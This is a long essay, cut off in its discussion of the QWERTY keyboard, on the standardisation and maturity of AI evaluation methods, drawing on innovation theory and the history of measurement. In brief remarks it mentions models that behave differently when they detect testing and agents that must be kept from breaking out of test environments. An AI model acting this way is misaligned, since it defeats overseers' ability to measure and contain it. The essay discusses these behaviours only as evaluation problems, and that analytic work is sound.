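# Standardisation and maturity of AI evaluation methods

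## What an AI evaluation is and what standardising one means

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI system. A tester gives the system tasks, records what it does, scores the results and reports them, usually as a single number. Companies that build AI run evaluations to guide their work and to advertise it. Buyers run them to choose a product, and governments run them to find out, for instance, whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack. They test in many different ways, so readers often cannot compare their results. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, published a draft guide to one common type of evaluation. In its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST wrote that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

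Standardising an evaluation means getting many testers to do some part of it the same way. Both the part that is standardised and the extent to which testers are obliged to comply vary widely.

### One evaluation from start to finish

A hypothetical tax office wants to know whether an AI model could fix bugs in its software. It would go through roughly the steps in *Best Practice*, a 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

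The office first decides what it wants to measure and why. "Repairs faults in our own code without a programmer's help" is specific enough, while "good at programming" is too vague. The office should also write down what it is leaving out, such as faults that require a redesign.

It then needs tasks, so it collects 400 faults that its programmers repaired in past years. This private collection is not a benchmark in the usual sense, because no research community has adopted it. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, define a benchmark as data plus a scoring metric that a community of researchers has adopted as a shared way to compare methods.

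A language model only turns text into more text, so the office also needs a harness, which is the software and settings that give the model its tasks and tools. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the layer that assembles the model's input, passes on its tool calls, checks its outputs and controls when to retry or stop. Many researchers call all or part of the harness a "scaffold".

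Elicitation, which comes before the real test, means prompting and equipping the model so that the test shows what it can do. A model may fail only because its instructions were unclear. The office therefore tries out different prompts and settings, but it must not try them on the faults it will use for the final score, or it will tune the prompts to those faults. As a rule of thumb, the International Network suggests using a handful of items for first exploration and 70–80% for tuning, and keeping 20–30% unused until the final test. The office uses 5 faults for exploration, 295 for tuning and 100 for the final test.

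Scoring is easy here because a repair counts if the program then passes the office's own automated checks. The model repairs 64 of the 100 faults, so the office reports a score of 64%.

That number is the share of these 100 faults that the model repaired, and it is also an estimate of how the model would do on similar faults. The trade news site ExecutiveGov reported that NIST has pointed out that the two can differ and call for different calculations. If the 100 faults are a random sample, the usual 95% interval for the estimate runs from about 55% to 73%. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

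The last step is to decide whether to start a live trial. The office had resolved to do so with any model that repairs at least 60% of faults. The score is above 60%, but the interval extends below it, so the office must either collect more faults or accept some risk of being wrong. Without such a rule, the evaluation would have had little point. Manheim notes in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that information has no value, in a formal sense, if it changes nobody's actions.

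### The main formats

The tax office ran an agent task, which is one of several general forms that an evaluation can take.

- In a multiple-choice test the model picks one of several given answers, and a short program checks the choice.
- Open questions have many acceptable answers, so a grader applies a written rubric. The grader is often a second language model. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, advise against a grader from the same family as the model under test, because models tend to favour their own kind of output.
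- In human preference voting, people compare two models' replies and choose the better one. The website Chatbot Arena ranks models from such votes.
- In an agent task the system works through many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor, and the tester checks the outcome.
- In red-teaming, testers play the attacker and try one approach after another to get past a system's safeguards.
- Tests of tendencies, or propensity evaluations, concern how a system is likely to behave when several courses are open to it. A tester might look for how often it misleads a user, for example.
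- A human uplift trial compares people who have the AI's help with people who have only the usual means, such as an internet search. The trial measures the people's performance.
- In an open-world evaluation, researchers set a system a long task in real surroundings and study closely what it did. They give up the large number of small, uniform items that makes averaging possible.

One person can run a multiple-choice test in an afternoon, while an uplift trial needs volunteers, supervision and often months of work. Formats that take less time and labour therefore have an advantage unrelated to how well they measure. The International Network warns that deciding to automate pulls testers towards whatever a machine can easily score.

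### One model, two harnesses

Suppose the tax office had used a plainer harness, which gives the model the fault report and the relevant files and accepts only one repair. The original harness let the model run the office's checks, read the error messages and try again up to five times. With the plainer harness, the same model repairs 49 of the same 100 faults instead of 64, so it misses the 60% bar.

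Gaps of this size occur in practice. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 model scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, under the harness that the benchmark's leaderboard applies to every model, and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. Six leading models tested under the common harness scored within 4.9 points of one another, about half the gap from changing the harness. The figures come from a vendor-run leaderboard, so they deserve some caution.

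However, changing the harness does not always change model rankings much. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely different harnesses agree when ranking the same models, with higher values meaning closer agreement. Agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, though the lower figure has a wide margin of error (0.004 to 0.577).

The right choice between the tax office's two scores depends on what the office is choosing. If it will install the model with the richer harness, 64% is the relevant score. If it wants to compare models, it should run them all in the same harness, or in several. *Claw-Eval* (2026) ran 14 models through identical code and avoided commercial harnesses, because these change between releases and nobody can then reproduce the old scores.

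### Construct validity, reliability and saturation

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. Bean and colleagues break a benchmark into four parts, each of which can fail: a phenomenon, a task that represents it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim based on the score. In the GSM8K benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. A high score shows directly that a model gets such problems right, but it takes a further inference to conclude that the model can reason mathematically. NIST uses nearly the same example to explain construct validity.

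A newer case shows how much evaluators may have to infer from a test score. In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with NIST's AI centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale wanted to study how much "uplift" a novice could get from a language model. The article reports accuracies of about 50% for models in general and 67% for the best. These accuracies don't measure uplift, because a novice may ask the wrong question or fail to carry out a correct answer, and might have found the same answer in a textbook. Measuring uplift would require comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

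A test is reliable if it gives the same result when someone repeats it. A reliable test can still be invalid, since a set of trivial faults might give the tax office the same score every time and reveal nothing about serious ones. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports two runs of one of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models with identical settings, which scored 0.733 and 0.867. The test had only 15 tasks, so the difference comes to two of them. Chance affects scores on larger tests too, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Manheim adds other causes, such as a slightly different model version or prompt.

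A sound benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that its top scores are so high or so close together that it no longer separates the best systems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) counts a benchmark as saturated only if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and also near the highest observable score. If the best models all score 30%, the benchmark has stagnated rather than saturated, and a new kind of model may still pull ahead. A human-level score isn't enough for saturation either, because models above that level may still differ. Saturation of a valid benchmark can be good news, because the task may be solved.

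They turn the closeness of the top scores into an index between 0 and 1:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of that gap

Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error using the square root of the number of questions, so that a few huge benchmarks don't dominate the results. For a benchmark of 900 questions on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 92%, they would use 30. The standard error is then about 6.4 points, R (the gap between the two scores divided by the standard error) is 0.47, and the saturation index is 0.80, which they class as high. With all 900 questions, the standard error would be 1.2 points and the index about 0.001, which they class as very low.

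They tested the effect of this choice on their own data. The ranking of the benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same class out of five. Their ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore more reliable than the exact share in their main finding, that nearly half of 60 benchmarks show saturation.

### Four kinds of standard

If researchers copy a convenient harness from each other for long enough, it becomes a de facto standard, even without an official body. *Claw-Eval*, for example, uses a minimal harness, following earlier work on the programming benchmark SWE-bench. Most such standards presumably begin this way.

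Voluntary guidance is official advice that nobody has to follow. Examples are NIST's January draft and the November draft that NIST announced in its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for super intelligence. A formal standard is a document that a recognised standards body has agreed and published, usually after long negotiation among its members. Manheim mentions that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is developing one for language model evaluation.

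A legal requirement binds testers whether or not they agree to it. Carro and colleagues note that several provisions of the European Union's AI Act involve benchmarks.

Guidance can become legally binding without any change to its text. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* gives the example of an older NIST catalogue of security controls, which US procurement rules now require federal contractors to implement. An evaluation guide that is voluntary now could become binding in the same way.

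### Six layers that a standard can fix

Whatever its legal status, a standard may cover a little of the testing process or nearly all of it.

1. Vocabulary. The International Network calls one set of tasks an "evaluation" and the whole exercise a "testing run", and it acknowledges that others call the set a "benchmark" and the exercise an "evaluation". NIST counts agreement on basic concepts and terms among the purposes of AI standards.
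2. Reporting, or what a tester must disclose. Zhang and colleagues want every agent score to come with a description of its harness, and they leave the choice of harness open.
3. Software. Shared packages such as Inspect and Moonshot query the models, handle errors and keep logs, so that each tester need not write this code afresh.
4. Procedure, such as the rule that the final score must come from untouched items. A NIST draft of August 2026 sets out a four-stage method by which organisations build their own tests; ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts it with one-size-fits-all testing.
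5. The task set. Everyone who uses DualChem puts the same 600 questions to their models.
6. The pass threshold, the score at which a decision changes. For the tax office this was 60%.

A body can fix the vocabulary or the reporting and leave testers free in everything else. A rule that sets a threshold must also fix the task set and the harness, because the tax office's 60% means something different with the plain harness than with the richer one.

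### Maturity and lock-in

Scholars of innovation have described industries in which many rival designs compete until one dominant design wins. One question about the maturity of AI evaluation is whether it is moving through similar stages towards a dominant method, a format that most testers use by default. Another is whether adopting one format early would cause lock-in, in which people keep using that format because others do, even when a different one would serve them better.

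In the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, published up to 2024, no response format had a majority. Free responses appeared in 46.4% and multiple choice in 40.0%, with some benchmarks using both. For scoring, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching. Practice therefore seems to have converged more on scoring than on response format. These figures don't explain why testers chose exact matching. They may have found it inexpensive and good enough, or they may have wanted scores they could compare with everyone else's.

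A field can converge without lock-in. Testers might all adopt one method because the evidence favours it, keep full records of their runs, and move to a better method within a year of its arrival. Lock-in can also come first, for example if a government writes a format into its purchasing rules while researchers still disagree about whether it measures the right thing. Companies would hire staff to run it and build up years of scores, so by the time the researchers settled the question, switching would cost every company money and make new results hard to compare with old ones.

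## Models of how methods mature

The idea that rival designs compete until one wins comes from studies of manufacturing. In the 1970s, the US business scholars William Abernathy and James Utterback argued that companies mostly change what they make (product innovation) when an industry is young, and how they make it (process innovation) when it is old. Between the two periods, one version of the product becomes the dominant design, which competitors must imitate to keep their customers.

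In AI evaluation, a new format such as the agent task would be a product innovation, and a cheaper or more reliable way to run agent tasks would be a process innovation. If tests mature as cars did, researchers will probably invent many formats at first and later spend most of their effort on running one well.

### From new products to cheaper production

Utterback's *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries* reprints tables from his 1978 article with Abernathy, which divides an industry's development into three phases. In the fluid phase, companies don't yet know what buyers will want from the product, which he calls target uncertainty. They also don't know which research will prove useful, so they spread it widely. Part of the comparison follows.

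| | Fluid | Transitional | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies compete on | How well the product works | Variety of products | Cost |
| Typical innovation | Frequent major changes to products | Major changes to production | Small improvements to both |
| Measures of performance | Vague, often not numerical | Settling, but different for each product | Well defined, mostly cost and quality |
| Equipment | General-purpose, with skilled workers | Partly automated | Specialised and mostly automatic |
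| Cost of changing the process | Low | Moderate | High |

In a fluid phase, people disagree about what makes a product good as well as which product is best. Evaluators disagree in a similar way when some want a cheap, repeatable test and others want one that predicts how a system will do at work.

Utterback's best-known example is Ford. Between 1905 and 1909 the company developed and sold five different engines, with two to six cylinders, from a workshop full of general-purpose tools. It then settled on the Model T, and within 15 years it was making 2 million engines a year of the same basic design. The light bulb had a similar history. Manufacturers had the tungsten filament and the vacuum bulb by 1909. Small changes up to 1955 cut the price of a 60-watt bulb from $1.60 to $0.20 and the labour in each bulb from 3 minutes to about 11 seconds.

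Utterback chose these famous successes with hindsight, and he and Abernathy labelled most of their 1978 tables "hypotheses". John Tilton's count of semiconductor innovations, which Utterback cites, is better evidence because it covers a whole industry. Eight of the 13 major product innovations between 1950 and 1968 came in the first seven years, when companies made less than 5% of the period's sales.

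### After a breakthrough

Abernathy and Utterback expected one dominant design in the life of a product. *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs* (Anderson and Tushman, 1990) describes a cycle that can repeat. It begins with a technological breakthrough, called a discontinuity. During the era of ferment that follows, the new technology competes with the old one, and many versions of the new technology compete with each other. Then a dominant design emerges, and companies improve it in small steps until another breakthrough restarts the cycle.

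They tested this on the cement industry from 1888 to 1980, glass from 1893 to 1980 and minicomputers from 1958 to 1982. A design counted as dominant if one configuration, or a narrow range of them, accounted for more than 50% of new sales or installations and kept a 50% share for at least four years. Where patents played no large part, a breakthrough generally led to a single standard, and sales always peaked after the dominant design had emerged. The breakthrough itself never became the dominant design, which also lagged behind the best performance the industry had reached by then.

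Such a lag can be a sensible trade-off. Utterback notes that the DC-3, the airliner that dominated the late 1930s, was the most economical large, fast plane that could fly long distances, although it was not the largest, fastest or longest-range aircraft of its day. In evaluation, a cheap set of chemistry questions might likewise be adopted over human uplift trials. Whether that would be a good trade-off depends on the decision at stake.

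Anderson and Tushman also found that most of the technical progress they observed came during eras of ferment. If the same is true of evaluation, a standard that ended the ferment early would cut off the period in which methods improve most. But the finding doesn't establish that the standard slows progress. Companies may stop experimenting because the large gains have run out. The sample of three industries is also small. Small improvements can also add up. By Utterback's account, refinements of the DC-3 concept cut airlines' operating costs per passenger-mile by a further 50%.

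Anderson and Tushman expected the ferment after a breakthrough to last longer when the breakthrough made existing skills obsolete, according to *P. Anderson and M. Tushman*, a page of study notes on their paper. The move from multiple-choice tests to agent tasks was partly a change of this sort. A team that could write good questions and a short marking program now also had to build realistic software environments and keep an agent from breaking out of them. On this theory, evaluators should expect a fairly long period of experimentation.

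Fernando Suárez divided such a contest more finely in *Battles for technological dominance* (2004). Davies, in *Life cycles and transitions*, a set of MIT lecture slides, reproduces his five milestones:

1. An organisation begins applied research in a new field.
2. Someone produces a working prototype.
3. A company launches the first commercial product.
4. A clear early front runner appears.
5. One of the early designs becomes dominant.

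The early front runner in a contest may not become the dominant design, which matters for anyone trying to judge a contest in progress. Apple was the early front runner in personal computers in the 1970s, but the PC with Microsoft's software and Intel's processors became the dominant design. A format that led AI evaluation for a year or two could lose its place in the same way.

### What critics object to

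Murmann and Frenken (2006), in *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs*, reviewed all the empirical studies they could find and concluded that scholars were using "dominant design" to mean several different things. For Abernathy, a dominant design spreads almost completely through its industry. Anderson and Tushman required only half the market. Others defined it by the product's core components and how they fit together, without requiring any market share.

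Another difficulty is knowing when a design has become dominant. Anderson and Tushman's definition requires four years of sales figures, and they accepted that people can recognise a dominant design only in retrospect. Utterback, however, cites George White's claim that observers can spot one early. White's signs include lifting a technical limit without imposing a severe new one, and making improvements in other parts of the product more valuable. Agent tasks lift a limit because testers can study long pieces of work, but they also impose a new one because every score now depends on a harness. White's signs could therefore be used to argue for or against agent tasks as a dominant design.

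The answer also depends on how broadly a design is defined. Murmann and Frenken point out that Abernathy considered the internal combustion engine to have been dominant in 1902, when it beat steam and electricity, and the V-8 engine to have been dominant in the 1930s. Both claims can be true because one concerns a general principle and the other a particular layout. In evaluation, "agent tasks" might pass the 50% test even if no single way of building or scoring them comes close. The choice of period matters too, since a benchmark that saturates within two years can't meet a four-year test, though its format might.

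Some industries don't fit the pattern. The economist Steven Klepper argued that certain industries never had a dominant design. According to Murmann and Frenken's table of earlier studies, Frenken, Saviotti and Trommetter (1999) examined four products and found lasting convergence in two, helicopters and microcomputers. Aircraft had a dominant design only from 1933 to 1942, and motorcycles only from 1937 to 1949. Variety then increased because people used these machines for a growing range of purposes. Utterback, by contrast, reports no major innovation in commercial aircraft designs between 1936 and the jets of the 1950s. The accounts may differ because he studied airliners and the others studied aircraft in general.

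AI evaluation resembles the aircraft case at least in that developers, buyers and governments test models for different purposes. The field could therefore settle on a dominant method for each purpose without ever settling on one for all of them.

Scholars also disagree about why a design wins. Murmann and Frenken sort the explanations into five types:

- The design is the best compromise between competing demands.
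- Making one design in large numbers is cheaper.
- A design becomes more useful to each user as others adopt it, so an early lead feeds on itself.
- Companies manoeuvre, for example by licensing their design to rivals.
- Interested parties negotiate, as they did over flight simulators and nuclear power stations.

A test format's popularity is evidence of its quality if it wins because it is the best compromise, but much weaker evidence if it wins through an early lead or a negotiation.

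Murmann and Frenken propose treating a product as a hierarchy of parts. A part is core if changing it affects many of the product's functions, and a dominant design is a set of designs that share the core parts. The outer parts can keep changing quickly. In an evaluation, the scoring rule looks like a core part. Exact matching requires tasks with a single correct answer, which limits what the test can cover and how much software it needs. The distinction between core and outer parts may explain how the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed could converge on exact matching while no response format had a majority.

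### Kuhn on paradigms and Chang on thermometers

Tests are also measuring instruments, and historians of science have studied how measurement matures. Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that researchers in a mature science work within a paradigm, a shared body of theory and model solutions that they use to judge which problems are worth solving and what would count as an answer. Before a field has a paradigm, rival schools each start again from their own first principles. Once it has one, most researchers do what Kuhn called normal science, which is solving puzzles within the paradigm. As results that don't fit the paradigm accumulate, researchers may eventually abandon it for another.

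The resemblance to dominant designs is not a coincidence, since Abernathy and Kim Clark drew on Kuhn in their 1985 paper. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, *Innovation*, they argued that a dominant design makes regular innovation possible, and that regular innovation then tends to lock the design in.

A paradigm includes a theory, which a dominant design can lack. In an essay on measurement in physics, Kuhn argued that scientists usually need a good deal of theory before they can learn much from their measurements. By that standard, a shared format would not make AI evaluation a mature science. Evaluators could all use agent tasks and still have no theory of what makes one task harder than another for a model. Without such a theory, they would have no good reason to expect a model that repairs 64% of one office's software faults to do about as well on another's.

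Hasok Chang, a philosopher and historian of science, is more encouraging about measurement without a settled theory. His main example is the thermometer. A mercury thermometer is accurate if mercury expands evenly as it warms. Checking this requires knowing the true temperature, which can only be found with another thermometer, whose fluid would need the same check. The problem mattered in practice because different fluids give different readings. If a mercury and an alcohol thermometer are both marked 0 at water's freezing point and 100 at its boiling point, with equal degrees between, their readings will differ by several degrees in the middle of the scale.

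Scientists resolved this circularity gradually. They began with the bodily sense of hot and cold, built instruments that agreed with it in obvious cases, and then trusted the instruments where the two conflicted. They adopted boiling water as a fixed point, discovered that its temperature varied with the air pressure and even the vessel, and specified the conditions more tightly. In the 1840s the French scientist Victor Regnault tested which type of thermometer gave consistent readings when he varied its construction, without assuming that any particular fluid was right. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed well, so he preferred air. Thermodynamics later supplied a definition of temperature that didn't depend on any one fluid. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which scientists use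 an imperfect instrument to build a better one and then use the better one to correct the first.

Evaluators can adapt Regnault's test without knowing a model's true ability, by running the same models through slightly different harnesses and checking whether the rankings agree. The rankings largely agreed on CORE-Bench Hard but disagreed on OnlineMind2Web. Failing this test is a serious problem for a format, whatever it is meant to measure, but a format can pass and still be invalid.

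The thermometer's history also suggests that measurement needs both variety and standards. Regnault needed several kinds of thermometer to compare, so an early agreement to use only mercury would have deprived him of his evidence. But he also needed agreed fixed points to make the readings comparable. In AI evaluation, the nearest thing to a fixed point may be an old published model that its developers no longer change. Testers could run it through each new harness to see how much the harness alone changes the score.

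### Two accounts of maturity in AI evaluation

In *We need a Science of Evals* (2024), Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that tests models, applied the idea of stages directly to evaluation. It says that most scientific and engineering fields pass through three stages. In a nascent field, researchers explore different procedures and define basic terms. During maturation, companies, academics and governments agree informally on good practice. A mature field has formal standards and statistical estimates of confidence. It is "ready for law" because people agree on how to run a test and on what should follow from each result.

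Apollo Research placed tests for dangerous capabilities at an early stage of maturity. It cited Sclar and colleagues, who found that small changes in prompt formatting could shift a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. It also described a 2023 dispute over MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Google reported that Gemini Ultra, using a new prompting technique, had beaten OpenAI's GPT-4. When testers instead sampled 32 answers and took the majority vote, GPT-4 came out ahead. Within days Microsoft had published another technique and a slightly higher score. These models are now old, but the gaps between harnesses on SWE-bench Pro show that results still depend on how a model is tested.

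In this account, researchers in a mature field could say what a test measures, how much of the range of possible inputs it covers, and whether a rerun gives the same result. They could also predict something about future systems and perhaps guarantee, for instance, that a bad outcome is less likely than 1 in 10,000 under normal use. These are useful questions to ask about any evaluation, but the claim that fields generally pass through the three stages has less support. Apollo Research illustrates it with one example, aviation, which it describes as nascent in the early 1900s, maturing from about 1920 to 1950, and mature after about 1960.

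The aviation case suggests that a field can mature without converging. Frenken, Saviotti and Trommetter found that aircraft lost their dominant design in 1942 and became more varied, and Apollo Research dates the maturing of the safety rules to after that. Engineers could share ways of testing for metal fatigue without building the same plane. AI evaluators might similarly share rules on statistics and disclosure while running very different tests.

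In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) also look to other industries, but their description of maturity includes no dominant method. They want three properties: tests that are relevant to real-world performance, measures that researchers keep refining, and institutions that can fund the work and enforce norms. They reject the idea that one evaluation could suit every purpose. Citing Rauh and colleagues, they report that by December 2023 fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI considered how people interact with the system.

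Weidinger and colleagues apply refinement to what is measured as well as to the instrument. In car safety, for example, carmakers at first blamed accidents on drivers. Attention later turned to how well a car protects the people inside it, and European rules then extended safety to pedestrians and cyclists. Weidinger and colleagues also cite Chang's work on thermometers, and they recommend combining several methods because no single instrument is perfect. To study misinformation, they would check the factual accuracy of a model's output, test whether people find its claims believable, and trace how those claims spread through wider systems. A standard that covered only factual accuracy would leave out most of the problem.

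Their history of car safety also reverses the order Apollo Research wants, in which methods are ready before the law relies on them. The United States passed its safety law in 1966, and the agency created by that law then built much of the testing regime. The example suggests that a law can also fund work to improve methods, provided that it creates a body able to revise them.

### Where the comparison with products fails

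Test formats compete less directly than engines did, because a car buyer usually wants one car, while an AI developer can run 20 different tests on the same model. Several formats can therefore thrive together. Competition becomes sharper as tests become more expensive, because a tester with a fixed budget has to choose between them. Weidinger and colleagues report that one run of HELM, a large suite of language benchmarks from Stanford, on 30 models in 2022 took $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and 20,000 hours on specialised chips for the open ones. Older language benchmarks ran on a laptop in a few hours.

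What evaluators measure also changes much faster than what Regnault measured. Water boiled the same way throughout his work on thermometers, but AI models improve every few months, so a benchmark can become useless even if no one has invented a better one. Weidinger and colleagues describe developers producing benchmarks quickly because they expect them to be obsolete soon. In Anderson and Tushman's cycle, the ferment starts with a breakthrough in the industry's own technology, whereas in evaluation it can start with a breakthrough in the models being tested, as when language models learned to use tools and testers had to find out what the models could do with them.

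Dominance can make an AI evaluation less useful, whereas a cement kiln works just as well after every competitor has bought one. When a benchmark becomes popular, developers have a reason to train for it, and its questions are more likely to end up in training data. Scores then rise faster than ability. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, which would make results from a familiar format less informative about its behaviour elsewhere.

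This damage mainly affects particular task sets, so testers can keep using a format by writing new questions or keeping them secret. New questions will help less if developers learn to train for the format as a whole or if models learn to recognise it.

### Four signs of convergence

Without sales figures, an observer has to look for convergence in what evaluators publish and use. Four signs of convergence follow from the innovation models, though any of them can be misleading.

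1. **Fewer new formats.** According to the notes on their paper, Anderson and Tushman expected companies to introduce more new designs during ferment than afterwards. The equivalent count for evaluation is the number of formats that appear for the first time each year. The observer must decide beforehand how different two tests have to be, or the answer will follow from the definition. New benchmarks in an existing format don't count. A fall in the number could also mean that funding has dried up.

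2. **Concentration of use.** The natural measure is the share of testing that relies on the leading format, and whether it stays above half for several years. The result depends on what one counts. Suppose developers release 40 models in a year and publish 200 test results with them. Agent tasks make up 110 of the results but come from only 20 of the releases, while every release includes at least one of 60 multiple-choice results. Agent tasks then have 55% of the results, and multiple choice appears in 100% of the releases. Neither figure reveals which format people relied on when they made decisions.

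3. **Shared tools and rules.** If testers converge, they should write less of their own software and follow common procedures for running and reporting tests. This sign says more about some layers of evaluation than others. A package such as Inspect can run both multiple-choice questions and agent tasks, so thousands of people could use it without agreeing on a format. A rule on how to score one particular kind of test is stronger evidence.

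4. **Effort moving from invention to refinement.** This is Abernathy and Utterback's shift from product to process. An observer could sort each year's research into work that introduces a format and work that makes an existing one cheaper, more reliable or more valid. Replacement task sets belong with refinement, even though they arrive under new names. Otherwise a field that used one format throughout, and simply wrote harder questions every time models caught up, would look as if it were still inventing.

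## How early adoption can lock in a weaker method

Evaluators could show all four signs of convergence and still settle on a poor format. The economist Brian Arthur explained how this can happen even when every user chooses sensibly. His argument is best known from *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), but the model already appears in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983).

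The working paper begins with an island where cars have just arrived. Drivers don't mind which side of the road they use, as long as most others use the same one. A small event, such as a dog running into the road, leads more drivers to use one side, and soon everyone does, even if the other side is better. Paying a few drivers to switch would achieve little, because nobody wants to drive against the traffic.

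### Arthur's model

In the model, people arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies, A and B. Each person gets a standalone value, which is what the technology is worth to them if nobody else uses it, plus an amount r for every earlier adopter of the same technology. Half prefer A and half prefer B.

Suppose evaluation format A is a quick quiz and format B is a long, realistic task. Type R testers mostly want a fast score, while type S testers want to know how a system will do at work. With r = 0.5, their payoffs are as follows.

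| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10 + 0.5 × earlier users of A | 4 + 0.5 × earlier users of B |
| Type S | 4 + 0.5 × earlier users of A | 16 + 0.5 × earlier users of B |

B has a higher average standalone value than A, at 10 against 7. At first, though, each tester picks their own favourite. A's lead over B rises by one when a type R tester arrives and falls by one when a type S tester arrives, as if by coin toss.

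This changes if one format gets far enough ahead. Say a type S tester arrives when A has 40 users and B has 15. A is now worth 4 + 20 = 24 to this tester and B is worth 16 + 7.5 = 23.5, so the tester picks A. Type R testers still pick A too, so from then on A gains every new user and its lead can only grow. A wins once it leads by 25. In the same way, type R testers switch to B once B leads by 13. (At a lead of exactly 24 or 12 the two formats tie, and the example assumes that testers then keep their favourite.)

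The chance that A wins comes from an old result called gambler's ruin:

Chance that A wins = (x + b) ÷ (a + b)

A's lead at which type S testers switch to A is a, B's lead at which type R testers switch to B is b, and A's head start is x. A fair coin toss changes A's lead by zero on average, so A's average final lead must equal x. If P is the chance that A wins, A's lead ends at a with chance P and at −b with chance 1 − P. Setting the average of these, aP − b(1 − P), equal to x and solving for P gives the formula.

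| | r = 0.5 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A's lead at which type S switches to A | 25 | 121 |
| B's lead at which type R switches to B | 13 | 61 |
| A's chance from an even start | 13/38 (34%) | 61/182 (34%) |
| A's chance with a head start of 6 | 19/38 (50%) | 67/182 (37%) |
| Average number of adopters before lock-in, from an even start | 325 | 7,381 |

The weaker format wins about a third of the time from an even start, whether r is large or small. A larger r makes a head start matter more. Six early users of A raise its chance of winning by 16 percentage points when r is 0.5, but by only 3 points when r is 0.1. A larger r also brings lock-in sooner. The average number of adopters before lock-in is a × b, which is about 7,000 when r is 0.1. Few fields have that many organisations choosing a test format, so with the smaller r the two formats would probably coexist for as long as they were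 in use. Arthur accepts that lock-in is no longer certain when the number of adopters is limited.

The mix of testers can matter much more than a head start. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix about the model, gives a formula for types that arrive in unequal numbers. If 55% of arrivals are type R and r is 0.5, A wins 93% of the time from an even start, although B has the higher average value (9.4 against 7.3). If 45% are type R, A wins less than 1% of the time. The testers who run the most tests could therefore decide which method everyone else ends up using. In AI evaluation these are probably the developers, who need quick scores while building a model.

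In this example, a split between the two formats can be worse than lock-in to A. If half the testers used each format, they would all have their favourite, worth 13 on average, but each could compare results with only half of the others. With r at 0.5 and more than 12 earlier users, a new tester does better on average if everyone has chosen B than if users are split. With more than 24, the same is true even if everyone has chosen A. Strong benefits from sharing a format make a bad choice hard to undo, but they also make it more harmful to have no shared format.

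### What the model assumes

In Arthur's model, adopters choose once between two technologies and keep their choice. They can't wait to see what others do, and they consider only past adopters, not future ones. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price or pay people to try it. Each extra user makes a technology more valuable, however many users it already has.

Arthur considers what happens when some of these assumptions change. If the gains from wider use level off, both technologies may stay in use. Lock-in may be more likely if people look ahead, because those who expect A to win will choose A and so help it win. If r is negative, so that each new user makes a technology less attractive, people switch to whichever is behind and the two end up with equal shares. Arthur also describes cotton mills, which used two kinds of spinning machine into the 1920s. One was more efficient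 but needed particular grades of cotton, and mills had access to different grades. Testers with different purposes might keep using two formats for a similar reason.

In the model, someone who wants to reverse a lock-in has to act early. A type S tester needs a subsidy of just over 0.5 to choose B when A leads by 25, and more than 38 when A leads by 100. A funder who waits for proof that A is the weaker format may no longer be able to afford the subsidy.

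Arthur thought that the most common real cases don't follow his model exactly. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, but by the time those conditions change, too much depends on it. His examples include the programming language FORTRAN and Britain's narrow railways. This kind of lock-in seems the more likely danger in AI evaluation because the systems under test change so quickly. Testers didn't need to choose multiple-choice questions by accident, since they were a reasonable way to test models that could only answer questions.

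### The typewriter keyboard

The most famous supposed case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, tells how Christopher Sholes spent six years improving an early typewriter whose typebars jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. He rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce the jamming. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873 and finished the layout. It sold few machines at first, and the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s.

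Other companies then built typewriters without typebars, which had no need of QWERTY. Some used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row held ten letters that make up more than 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these machines began to offer QWERTY as well. By David's account, touch typing had made the difference. When people began to teach it in the late 1880s they taught it on Remington's layout, and three conditions then led to lock-in:

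- Technical interrelatedness: a typewriter was useful only if the typist knew its layout.
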